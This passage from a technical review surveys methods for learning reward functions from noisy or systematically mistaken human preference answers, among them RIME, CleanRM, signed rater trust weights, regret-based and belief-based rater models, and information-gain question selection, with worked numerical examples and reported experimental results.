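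In the robot experiments, simulated teachers answered the queries. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward. With a Bradley-Terry teacher at β = 0.5, R3M raised the score from 0.67 to 0.85 on Ant, a four-legged robot, and from 0.41 to 0.65 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. Another teacher reversed its answers on the pairs with the largest reward gaps. When it reversed 6.25% of all answers, R3M scored 0.92 on Ant against 0.88 for plain training, but 0.90 against 0.94 on HalfCheetah, a running robot. When it reversed 25% of all answers, both methods failed, with scores of 0.26 and 0.21 on Ant.

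Bukharin and colleagues also combined R3M with DPO to train Llama-2 7B, a language model, on people's answers with no errors added. The win rate, as judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, another language model, rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries of Reddit posts. A simpler method trained one model, dropped the answers that this model supported only weakly, and trained again. It did slightly better on summaries (62.6%) but much worse on dialogue (55.1%), and took twice as much training.

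R3M assigned an offset to 1.2% of the dialogue answers and 10.8% of the summary answers, and Claude 3 agreed with these answers less often than with the rest. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the data contain false records. However, the percentages depend on the choice of c, and a correct answer on a close or unusual pair can also need an offset, so they are not estimates of the error rate.

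### Trusting, dropping or reversing a record

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, decides whether to use each answer. It builds on PEBBLE, the algorithm from the B-Pref tests that begins with a phase of exploration. For each stored answer, RIME measures the divergence between the answer and the reward model's prediction. When the rater chose one of the two clips, this divergence is −log p, the answer's ordinary loss. RIME keeps the answer as given if the divergence is below a lower threshold, reverses it if the divergence is above an upper threshold, and leaves it out if the divergence is in between. It repeats this sorting at every training step of the reward model, so an answer left out early may be used later.

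The lower threshold follows from a short argument. Suppose the loss on every correct record is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for a false one. The loss on a false record is therefore at least

−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, every false record has a loss of at least 2.35, so any record with a lower loss must be correct. If ρ is 0.69, which means the model gives both answers about equal probability on some pairs, the minimum loss for a false record is also 0.69, and the test cannot separate correct records from false ones.

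The true ρ is unknown, so RIME substitutes the largest loss among the records it trusted at the last update. It adds a margin, which starts at three standard deviations of the divergence and falls to one. RIME needs this margin because the agent keeps producing new kinds of behaviour, on which even correct answers have high losses. The upper threshold stays fixed at 3·log 10, or 6.9, so RIME reverses a record only if the model assigned the recorded answer a probability below one in a thousand.

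This is circular, because the program screens the answers with the same model it is trying to train. A model that goes wrong early can reject the answers that would have corrected it. Cheng and colleagues try to prevent this with a warm start. During PEBBLE's exploration phase, the agent earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. RIME trains the reward model to predict that reward, then keeps the reward model, the policy and the agent's estimates of future reward when the queries begin. This reduces the usual drop in performance at that point. But the warm start gives the model no information about what raters want, so the program screens the earliest answers against a measure of novelty.

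The main tests used B-Pref's Mistake teacher, at flip rates of up to 30%. The table gives average results at 30%, with returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the others. The "Dropping" method discards the records with the highest losses.

| Task | PEBBLE | With label smoothing | With dropping | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 431 | 425 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 125 | 117 | 295 | 301 |
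| Button Press | 22% | 28% | 74% | 80% |
| Hammer | 9% | 4% | 38% | 59% |

Label smoothing barely helped, as in the B-Pref tests. Dropping records came close to RIME on two of the four tasks, but the limit was set at 30% of the records, which matched the true error rate, an advantage RIME did not have. RIME did not improve on PEBBLE on Cheetah, where it averaged 602 over all the flip rates and PEBBLE averaged 605.

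Most of RIME's parts depend on one another. On Walker at a 30% flip rate, the warm start alone raised the return from 431 to 483 and the two thresholds alone raised it to 457, but together they raised it to 741. Without label reversal, the full method's return fell to 693. RIME also still needs more answers as errors become more common. With 500 answers on Walker, its return was 909 at a 10% flip rate and 493 at 30%, and it took 1,000 answers to reach 741 at the higher rate.

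Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to judge clips of a simulated one-legged robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward formula written by experts. Yet from only 100 answers, RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is surprising because, in the simulated results, RIME performed poorly on Walker at a 30% flip rate with five times as many answers. The tasks differ, but it may also be that many of the students' answers were not mistaken, because the students had a different idea of a good backflip from the one in the formula. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated errors that are closer to human ones.

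### When the error rate depends on the pair

A single flip rate is a poor description of most raters, who presumably make more errors on two long, similar essays than on a good answer and an insult. Xu and colleagues therefore let the flip rate vary with the pair. In their method, FA-DPO, the predicted probability of the record becomes

(1 − ε(pair))·p + ε(pair)·(1 − p)

This has the same form as the 2017 lapse term, except that the program learns ε from the average and difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and learned rewards. Training alternates between the flip model, which estimates ε, and the language model. A pair with an estimated ε of 0.5 has no effect on the language model, and above 0.5 the language model learns from the reversed answer.

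With 40% of the HH_Golden answers reversed, FA-DPO picked the better response 98.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% for plain DPO. Its win rate was 78.6%, compared with 54.1% for the best of the other methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, FA-DPO's win rate with 40% of the UltraFeedback answers reversed was 68.5%, compared with 56.1% for plain DPO.

These results are impressive, but the simulated errors suited the method. Xu and colleagues generated them with a logistic model that used the same kind of features as FA-DPO, reversing every answer for which the model's output exceeded 0.8. They then gave FA-DPO only the length features, to make the match imperfect. Errors that follow a fixed rule are much easier to find than scattered ones, even at a rate of 40%. On UltraFeedback with no added errors, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 68.2% for plain DPO, but the win rates were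 almost identical (66.9% and 67.0%).

It is also unclear whether the answers alone can, even in principle, reveal a varying flip rate. If people often choose the shorter of two long essays, they may be making errors on long essays, or they may like brevity. The proof that FA-DPO's flip model converges assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences. Pan and colleagues argue in *CleanRM* that varying error rates generally cannot be determined from noisy feedback alone.

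One way to add information is to compare each record with similar ones. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, an overlapping group, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), does this with a method called SelectiveRM, which uses ratings of single responses (good or bad) instead of comparisons. The program tries to match every record with one of the reward model's predictions. The penalty for a match is small if the two responses have similar meanings, as measured by a fixed language model, and the recorded rating is close to the predicted one. Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty, finds the best overall matching.

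SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of the records and trains on those, because matching all of them would mean fitting the false ones too. A record in which a response is marked bad matches poorly if the model rates similar responses highly, so it tends to be left out. The best κ in the experiments was roughly 1 minus the error rate, so the user still needs an estimate of that rate. Such estimates can differ widely. An automatic checker flagged 39% of HH-RLHF, a public dialogue dataset, while R3M found 1.2% of answers suspicious in dialogue data taken from the same set.

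Pan and colleagues measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in clean test ratings that the predictions explain. After they added errors to HelpSteer, a data set of human ratings, R² was 0.087 with plain training, 0.275 with the best rival method and 0.308 with SelectiveRM. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety data set, R² rose from 0.642 with plain training to 0.772 with SelectiveRM. They also prove a limit on the model's error relative to the true ratings, but it covers only the records that SelectiveRM keeps, not difficult cases that it discards because they look inconsistent. They acknowledge that the method can also fail if false records follow a consistent pattern, because they then look correct.

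CleanRM instead relies on a small set of checked records. For each response, a network estimates two error rates: μ, the chance that a good response is recorded as bad, and ν, the chance that a bad response is recorded as good. CleanRM uses these rates to calculate the expected true ratings, and adjusts its estimates until the joint distribution of responses and ratings nearly matches that of the checked set. It then applies the unbiased correction behind robust DPO, with separate weights for each record. If μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a record of "good" gives a weight of 1.17 to the recorded rating and −0.17 to its opposite, while a record of "bad" gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5.

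Pan and colleagues used 5% of the training data as the checked set and simulated errors in the rest, with error rates that varied from record to record. On HelpSteer, CleanRM reached an R² of 0.343, while the best competing method scored 0.291. Plain training scored −0.187, worse than predicting the average rating every time. When they replaced the individual error rates with a single rate, CleanRM's score fell to 0.100, so letting the rates vary accounted for a little under half of its improvement over plain training. They also used the reward models to train the language model Qwen3-8B, whose safety score on the HarmBench test was 0.794 with CleanRM and 0.665 with plain training.

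The checked set makes the estimates much more credible, but they still depend on the judgment of the people who checked it. If the camera angle hides a stumble from both the rater and the expert, the expert will approve the false record. Pan and colleagues also note that checked data can be expensive and that they have not yet extended CleanRM to comparisons, the format that most preference-based training uses.

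### Judging the rater instead of the answer

If the records show who gave each answer, the program can look for unreliable raters as well as unreliable records. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater a trust weight, t, and learn it together with the reward. The weight replaces β in the Bradley-Terry formula and can be negative. The program learns nothing from a rater at t = 0. A rater at t = −1 picks the worse clip in the running example 88% of the time, perhaps because they misread which key means "better". Such a rater is as informative as a reliable one if the program reverses their answers, but filtering those answers out would lose the information.

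During training, a rater's trust weight rises when their answers agree with the current reward model and falls when they disagree. The program divides all the weights by the largest, so they stay between −1 and 1. Because weights can be negative, reversing the sign of every reward and every weight leaves the predicted answers unchanged, and collecting more answers cannot show which version is right. If there are three honest raters and one contrarian, the model can fit the answers equally well by treating the three as contrarians and the one as honest, in which case the agent learns to do the opposite of what most people want.

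Hosseini and colleagues start with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in every rater, so the first update is in effect a majority vote. In simulations with three reliable raters and one contrarian, this led to the correct solution in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs when the rewards started from large random values. With one reliable rater and three contrarians, it never led to the correct solution. In tests with ten raters, training succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered contrarians. Raters who gave contrary answers only some of the time received weights near or slightly above zero, so their answers had little influence.

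Hosseini and colleagues report that their method produced better agents than PEBBLE or RIME in four simulated robot tasks. The contrarian rater in those tasks preferred the worse clip on every kind of pair, a pattern that suits their method and that RIME was not built to handle. Their proof that the answers determine the rewards and trust weights (apart from the sign) also requires raters to judge some of the same pairs, but the raters in the robot tasks all judged different ones. The proof therefore does not cover those tasks, although the shared reward model still links the raters' answers.

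Reliability estimates are also used to train language models. Hosseini and colleagues' method, RGPO, estimates each rater's reliability and the raters' underlying consensus from inconsistent answers, then changes the model more where reliable raters agree. RGPO mainly determines how much the answers should count, whereas a signed trust weight can turn a contrarian's answers into useful evidence.

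### When a minority view looks like an error

All these methods can treat an unusual preference as a false record. Suppose again that 60 raters in 100 want a fast walk and 40 want a smooth one, and that everyone answers sincerely. If we treat the 40 as errors and set ε to 0.4, robust DPO turns the 60:40 split into unanimous support for the fast walk. RIME reverses the minority's answers once its model is confident enough. With signed trust weights, a rater who disagrees with the majority on most pairs can get a negative weight, so each of that rater's votes for the smooth walk counts as a vote for the fast one.

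Some researchers count differences in taste as errors by definition. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias among the causes of incorrect labels. Pan and colleagues illustrate noise with two suitable replies to the same request, one offering practical help and the other reassurance. They acknowledge that neither quality always matters more, but their example treats the practical reply as the true preference and a choice of the reassuring one as an error. In CleanRM, whoever checks the small clean set therefore decides whose taste counts as correct.

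Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that their method is a majority rule and does not guarantee correctness. They point to Crowd-PrefRL, which can identify minority viewpoints, but in its tests, every user answered every query. Cheng and colleagues mention a method by Xue and colleagues that models diverse preferences directly but needed about 100 times as many answers as RIME's experiments used. Protecting minority views is possible, but it takes far more data than most of these methods are designed for.

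Recording who gave each answer helps to distinguish a rater's preferences from scattered mistakes, but not from consistent misjudgements. A rater who always prefers the smoother walk and one who always misses the same stumble can give very similar answers, and the program can tell them apart only if it includes some assumptions about how people misjudge what they see.

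## The view that wrong answers follow patterns that must be modelled

Suppose a rater compares two clips of three steps each. Clip A's only reward is 4.4 at the first step, and clip B's is 4 at the last, so A is better. But this rater, like B-Pref's Myopic teacher, gives each step only 0.9 times the weight of the next. The rater therefore values A at 4.4 × 0.81, or about 3.56, and picks B every time.

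As with the hidden stumble, more answers only confirm the mistake, and methods that look for false records won't find it. But a program that models the habit can still learn from this rater. From the choice of B, it infers only that 81% of A's payment is less than B's payment, which is true. If the payments swap places, the rater compares 3.24 with 4.4 and picks the clip that pays 4.4. If both come at the last step, the rater again picks 4.4 over 4. From these three answers, the program can work out that A's payment is larger than B's by less than a quarter. A program that models only chance errors would count two votes for A's payment and one for B's, and treat the one for B's as a random error.

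Researchers who favour this approach want the response model to describe how people judge. They have looked for patterns in what raters value in a clip, what they expect of the agent, what they think they saw and which habits they carry from one choice to the next.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters respond to the total reward in each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Bradley Knox and colleagues argue that people respond more to the quality of the agent's decisions. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible choices. Let V(s) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards. If every action has a predictable result, then

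regret = V(start) − [reward collected + V(end)]

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [regret(B) − regret(A)]))

The curve is the same as in Bradley-Terry, but regret replaces total reward. A segment that contains only the best choices has zero regret, and any other segment has positive regret.

For example, suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In clip A, it takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3), or 0. In clip B, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7), or 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so Bradley-Terry predicts an even split. At β = 1, the regret model predicts that the rater picks A 98% of the time, which seems much more plausible.

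Knox and colleagues also describe a car that speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the clip ends, and another that escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. A model based on total reward predicts that people will prefer the first clip, because the scrape is the only event in either clip that lowers the reward, while the regret model predicts that they will prefer the second. If actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the task, the two models always predict the same preference. Their predictions can differ for short clips from the middle of a run, the kind that Christiano and colleagues showed their raters.

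The full formula removes the effect of luck on the result. It adds up V(state) − Q(state, action) over the steps, where Q is the expected reward from taking that action and then following the best policy. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and pays 100 one time in a hundred. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the purchase has a regret of 1 whether or not the ticket wins. A rater who judges by total reward would prefer a winning purchase to no purchase by 98 points. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training and the display influence which one they judge. They suggest that the simpler formula, which doesn't remove luck, may suit people who judge outcomes.

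The regret model also meets the condition described earlier, that unlimited answers are enough to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour. The rater ranks segments with zero regret highest, and these are exactly the segments made up of best choices, so the program can use them to identify the best actions in every state. The proof holds even if the rater never makes a chance error.

If a rater makes no errors, preferences based on total reward do not always reveal the best action. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, while a gamble gives w or −10 with equal probability. The agent should gamble if w is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a rater who compares total rewards ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so the rankings cannot determine whether the agent should gamble. A rater who follows the regret model prefers the gamble when w is 11, even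 in a clip where it lost, and the safe action when w is 9.

The regret model also solves the problem of a constant added to every step's reward, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the regrets, and therefore the answers. When clips are a single step long, answers based on regret carry information about how much future reward should count, while answers based on total reward do not.

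These results show what the program could learn from people who follow the regret model. To test whether people follow it, Knox and colleagues recruited participants online and taught them to drive a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move lost 1 or 2 points depending on the road, a coin added 1, and a roadblock subtracted 1. The instructions gave these amounts in dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward and could compare both models with people's answers. After they removed participants who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 answers from 50 people remained.

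On answers held out from fitting, guessing had a loss of 0.69, the total-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which correspond to giving the recorded answer a probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. The regret model describes people better but still predicts their answers poorly. Part of its remaining loss comes from ties, on which neither model can do better than 0.69. There is more direct evidence for regret in pairs with the same difference in total reward, where people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

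The better response model also reduced the number of answers needed. When Knox and colleagues learned rewards from groups of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the total-reward model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always did. However, they had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model. Without those pairs, that model led to worse driving than moving at random.

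The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best choices, which is doubtful for tasks they don't know well. The delivery task tested this assumption to some extent, because its designers made bad driving easy to spot and the best route hard to find. Regret also takes a lot of computation, since V changes with every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximate V by calculating in advance how much of each feature, such as brick road or coins, each policy in a set would collect from each state. They then score every policy under a candidate reward with a weighted sum, and use roughly the highest score as V. This works if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they leave deep neural networks to later research.

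### What the rater expects of the agent

A rater who judges a clip against the best policy may overestimate the agent's ability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road away from it. If the short road is worth 8 points, the long road 5 and a fall −100, the short road is better only if the car falls on fewer than about 3% of trips. A rater who prefers the short road because a perfect driver would take it could teach an imperfect car to take it and drive off the cliff.

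Dandekar and colleagues therefore replace the best policy in the regret model with the policy that the rater expects the agent to follow after training:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [S(A) − S(B)]))

S adds up, over the steps of a clip, how much better each action is than what the expected policy would do on average in that state. If the rater expects perfect behaviour, S is minus the regret, and this model becomes the regret model. Two raters who want the same things and see the same clips can give opposite answers because one of them trusts the car more.

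According to Dandekar and colleagues, raters should hold whichever expectation leads them to give answers that train the best agent from the available pairs. With unlimited error-free answers and an agent that can carry out any policy, raters should assume perfect behaviour. With fewer answers or a less capable agent, a different assumption may work better.

Dandekar and colleagues also prove that if a wrong expectation leads the rater to misjudge the value of one action in one state by δ, the agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected reward, where γ is the discount factor for future reward. At γ = 0.9, a misjudgement of 1 point reduces expected reward by at most 10 points, and by less if the agent seldom visits that state. The proof covers error-free comparisons of single steps, with an agent that learns what to do in each state separately.

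They then simulated an agent on a small grid with two cliff cells. The agent sometimes took random actions, and a simulated rater answered according to an assumed rate of random actions. The table shows the agent's average return.

| Rate the rater assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
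| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When the true rate was 30% or 50%, the rater who knew it produced the best agent, by modest margins. But when the true rate was 10%, that rater's agent earned less than half as much as the agent of the rater who assumed perfection. The experiment supports the claim that assuming a perfect agent can do harm, but it does not show that a more accurate expectation always helps.

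To test whether such expectations affect real people's answers, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing faster driving and the other more cautious driving. In one pair, the car either overtook a slow driver or stayed behind. After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

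Participants who had seen the crash video chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the control group did not differ significantly from either group. Their written comments suggest that the crash video lowered participants' opinion of the car's abilities, but it may also have made them more nervous about driving in general, which would have the same effect on their answers. The study is good evidence that a video can shift people's preferences, but weaker evidence that they calculate the risk as the formula describes.

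### What the rater thinks the agent did

In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it seemed to be holding it. An ordinary program would learn that people like to see the hand in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose assigning the approval to the behaviour the evaluator believed they saw. If we know the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, we can conclude that they value grasping, and reward the agent for that.

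To make this precise, Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a list of features, such as "ball grasped", each present to some degree. The rater has a fixed weight for each feature:

rater's score for a clip = Σ weight × amount the rater believes is present

true value of the behaviour = Σ weight × amount actually present

The program uses the scores and the believed amounts to find the weights, then applies these weights to the actual amounts. The main theory assumes that raters can give numerical scores, and an appendix adapts it to choices between clips.

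The method requires knowing which features the rater cares about, how much of each feature any behaviour contains, and how much of it the rater believes each clip contains. The clips must also be varied enough to determine the weights. Lang and Forré prove that they are varied enough if the actual features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features that raters believed they saw in the clips, even if some of those beliefs are false.

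One example is a rater who checks computer code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the rater misses a security flaw in one piece of code and sees none in the others. We then can't tell how much the rater dislikes flaws, because a reward that favours flaws fits the scores just as well as one that penalises them. To fix this, we can add a piece of code with a flaw that the rater notices. If the rater gives −3 to this code and 2 to the code with the missed flaw, and otherwise believes the two to be alike, a flaw must have a weight of −5. We can then correct the score of the code with the missed flaw from 2 to −3.

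The same approach works for the stumble hidden by the camera angle. If we know the angle hides stumbles, and other clips show them clearly, the program can learn how much a stumble should lower the reward and subtract that amount.

Nobody can write down everything a rater cares about and believes, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute model can be enough if it "covers" the true one. A substitute covers the true model if, for any weights the rater might have, it has some weights that give the same scores and the same true values. If the clips also leave no ambiguity about the values under the substitute, the program can recover the correct values without knowing the rater's own features. A broader substitute is more likely to cover the true model, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity.

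They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below, so the top and bottom rows look the same, and cares only about whether the hand presses the button. A substitute with a separate weight for pressing in every layout covers this rater's model but is too broad. It could reward a press in one layout and penalise it equally in the mirror image, and this would not show in the rater's scores because the two layouts look identical from below. Requiring mirror images to have equal weights removes the ambiguity.

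For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from large pre-trained AI models, because the models' internal features may be rich enough to express a rater's concepts and beliefs. Their paper is theoretical, so it is not yet known whether this would work.

### Habits that persist and raters who change

People also tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who takes route A four days in a row even though route B is shorter. Most of us would expect route A again on the fifth day, but Boltzmann rationality, the usual model of noisy behaviour, still predicts B. It makes the probability of a sequence of actions proportional to exp(β × total reward), so past choices provide no information about the next one once we know the person's goal and current situation.

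Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The program starts with these probabilities and updates them using the person's actions. Suppose the commuter has a habit of taking either route A or route B and follows it on 90% of days, and the formula gives the A habit a starting probability of 27%. After four days on route A, the probability of the A habit is above 99.9%, so the program gives route A a 90% probability for the fifth day. A model that treats each day as a separate choice with a 27% chance of A would still give it 27%.

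Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model, the policy distribution, on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, Boltzmann rationality predicted players' next moves no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other people, even though its only human data came from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

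This is strong evidence that people's departures from the best action are not independent, but it concerns players' moves rather than raters' answers. Laidlaw and Dragan also knew the players' goal. They argue that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour. That is too strong as a general rule, because a program that does not account for random slips can still learn the right order from enough answers. The argument is more convincing for persistent habits, which do not average out. They expect their model to improve reward learning but leave the test to future work.

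For raters, the equivalent would be to keep a probability for each possible way of judging and update it with every answer. If we know that A's reward is 4.4 and B's is 4, and an otherwise error-free rater chooses B even once, we can infer that the rater gives the first step less than 91% of the weight of the last. The program could then allow for this weighting on pairs whose rewards are unknown.

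A person's pattern of errors may change. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner, 2023) summarises an argument by Lindner and Mennatallah El-Assady that models of human feedback must be personal, contextual and adaptive. People differ in personality and knowledge of the task. A doctor may evaluate a medical assistant's advice more carefully than the average person evaluates a phone assistant's. During a session, people also learn about the system and lose energy or motivation.

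All this is plausible, but Lindner concedes that more realistic models will probably make the learning problem harder. In the delivery study, 50 people gave about 36 answers each. If we gave each rater their own β and discount, and let both change halfway through, we would have to estimate four numbers per person from those answers while also learning the reward.

### A richer model can also be wrong

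The main objection to this approach is that any detail added to a response model may be wrong. Suppose clip A gives a reward of 4.4 and clip B gives a reward of 4, but A's reward comes two steps later. A rater who gives every step equal weight correctly picks A. If the program assumes that the rater uses a discount factor of 0.9, and is given B's reward, it infers that A's reward is more than 4/0.81, or 4.94. It would then choose A's reward over another of 4.6, a mistake the plain Bradley-Terry model would not make.

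The regret model has the same weakness. A rater who thinks the car is clumsy may prefer the long road out of caution. A program that assumes the rater expects perfect driving could infer that the rater dislikes speed or cliffs, and the car would still avoid the short road after it had learned to drive well.

Learning the rater's pattern from the answers does not fully solve the problem. A choice of B could come from a rater who discounts early steps or from one who values B's payment more. Lang and Forré give an extreme example, a model with a single feature called "goodness". It can fit any rater, but specifying it requires already knowing the true values. Later experiments and theorems show how far a wrong response model can distort the reward.

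Supporters of richer models can reply that the plain model also makes strong assumptions. It treats every step as equally memorable and every clip as fully visible, so leaving these details out is no safer than guessing them, and a richer model only has to be less wrong than the plain one. In the delivery study, regret predicted people's answers better than total reward did, even though the best route was often hard to recognise. This is the best evidence for the approach so far, because Knox and colleagues tested it from people's answers through to an agent's behaviour, but it comes from 50 people and one small grid.

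We can also measure how people judge on tasks where we know the true reward, then apply the result to tasks where we don't. The delivery study made this possible by teaching participants the reward in dollars. But judgement may depend on the setting, as Lindner argues, so a discount measured on delivery vans may not apply to essays. Knox and colleagues suggest also encouraging raters to judge in a way that matches the model's assumptions.

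The most cautious option is to leave the uncertain detail unspecified and choose pairs for which it doesn't affect the rater's answer. If both payments come at the last step, the short-sighted rater picks 4.4 over 4 whatever the discount is. Choosing such pairs requires some idea of which patterns to guard against, but not their exact size.

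## The view that errors should be reduced when the question is asked

One way to prevent wrong answers is to choose pairs on which a rater's bad habit makes no difference. Some researchers go further and choose the question, display, instructions and rater to reduce errors. They argue that a wrong answer is often easier to prevent than to correct. If a camera angle hides a stumble, no method can find the error from the answers alone, but adding a second camera prevents it. Prevention also saves effort when errors are random. By the earlier formula for close pairs, cutting the flip rate from 10% to 5% reduces the number of answers needed by about a fifth.

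### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) criticises volume removal, a popular rule for choosing questions. The rule picks the question whose answer is expected to rule out the most candidate rewards, which in practice means one whose possible answers all look equally likely. In the paper's example, a program has to learn how fast a household robot should move, and the rater's preferred speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. The question that splits this range most evenly is whether the rater prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but nobody watching the robot could tell these speeds apart.

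They propose choosing the question with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, if the reward were known)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a question with two answers, it is 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term measures the uncertainty in the program's prediction of the rater's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain if the rater's preferences were known exactly, which under the response model is the rater's own hesitation. A question scores well if the program can't predict the answer but the rater can give it confidently.

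For example, suppose the program assigns equal probability to the rater caring about speed and caring about smoothness. One pair shows a fast, jerky walk and a slow, smooth one, and the clip with the quality the rater cares about has a reward 2 higher than the other. At β = 1, the rater picks the better clip 88% of the time. The program's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the rater's is 0.53, so the information gain is 0.47 bits. Another pair shows two nearly identical walks, whose rewards differ by only 0.2 in one direction or the other. The rater now picks the better clip 55% of the time, so the rater's uncertainty rises to 0.993 bits and the gain falls to 0.007. An answer about the first pair therefore gives about 66 times as much information as an answer about the second.

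Volume removal gives these pairs the same score because the program assigns equal probability to both answers in each case. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question scores higher under volume removal than one that shows the same clip twice. Volume removal works in practice because the search usually settles on another question first. Christiano and colleagues select pairs on which several reward models disagree, and this rule is less prone to the fault. If every model predicts a near-tie, the models agree and the pair scores low.

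Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into baskets, and reaching around an obstacle with a robot arm. They used 100 simulated raters with randomly chosen preferences. Information gain learned the preferences faster in every task and led to fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions. But it led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so its advantage in ease comes in large part from the difficulty of volume removal's questions. The simulated raters also followed the response model that the selection rule assumes.

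In tests with real people, fifteen participants judged the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve judged a physical robot arm. In each task, they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also found fewer pairs indistinguishable with these questions, and they preferred the behaviour that the program learned from their answers to them (p < 0.05). The study could not count wrong answers because the participants' true rewards were unknown. Higher ease ratings don't establish that there were fewer errors, since a rater can find a question easy and still answer it wrongly.

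The 2019 paper also claimed that choosing the best question at each step comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) states that information gain has no such guarantee. An answer can make a later question more useful than it first appeared, and a program that looks only one question ahead doesn't plan for this.

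They also reduce the number of questions by starting with a demonstration of the task. In simulations that used volume removal, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 20 to 35 questions alone, depending on the task. But on the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one. A demonstration can spare the rater some difficult comparisons, but it also introduces errors.

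### Letting raters say more than A or B

If a rater can't see any difference between two clips, a forced choice produces a coin flip that looks like a preference. Bıyık and colleagues therefore add an "about equal" option to the response model. They assume that the rater notices a difference only if it exceeds some threshold, δ:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − [R(A) − R(B)]))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

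In terms of Thurstone's wavering impressions, the rater picks a clip if its impression is stronger than the other's by more than δ, and otherwise calls the clips equal. With δ = 0, the formula becomes Bradley-Terry at β = 1. With δ = 1 and a reward gap of 2, the rater picks the better clip 73% of the time, calls the clips equal 22% of the time and picks the worse clip 5% of the time. Under a forced choice, the rater would pick the worse clip 12% of the time.

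In the simulations, the extra option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning. Part of the benefit came from the "about equal" answers themselves, because they indicate a small gap. When the program discarded them, it learned more slowly in three of the four tasks. The option also helped when the program didn't know each rater's threshold. B-Pref similarly found that a teacher who could declare ties sometimes produced better agents than one who always chose.

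A "can't tell" answer is harder to interpret. If a rater skips a pair because the video failed, the chance of a skip is the same under every candidate reward, so the program can safely drop the pair. But people may also skip pairs that look equally good. If the rater with δ = 1 does this and the program ignores the skips, it still ranks the options correctly but gets the sizes of the gaps wrong. The remaining answers imply a gap of 2.7 when the true gap is 2, and of 0.29 when it is 0.2.

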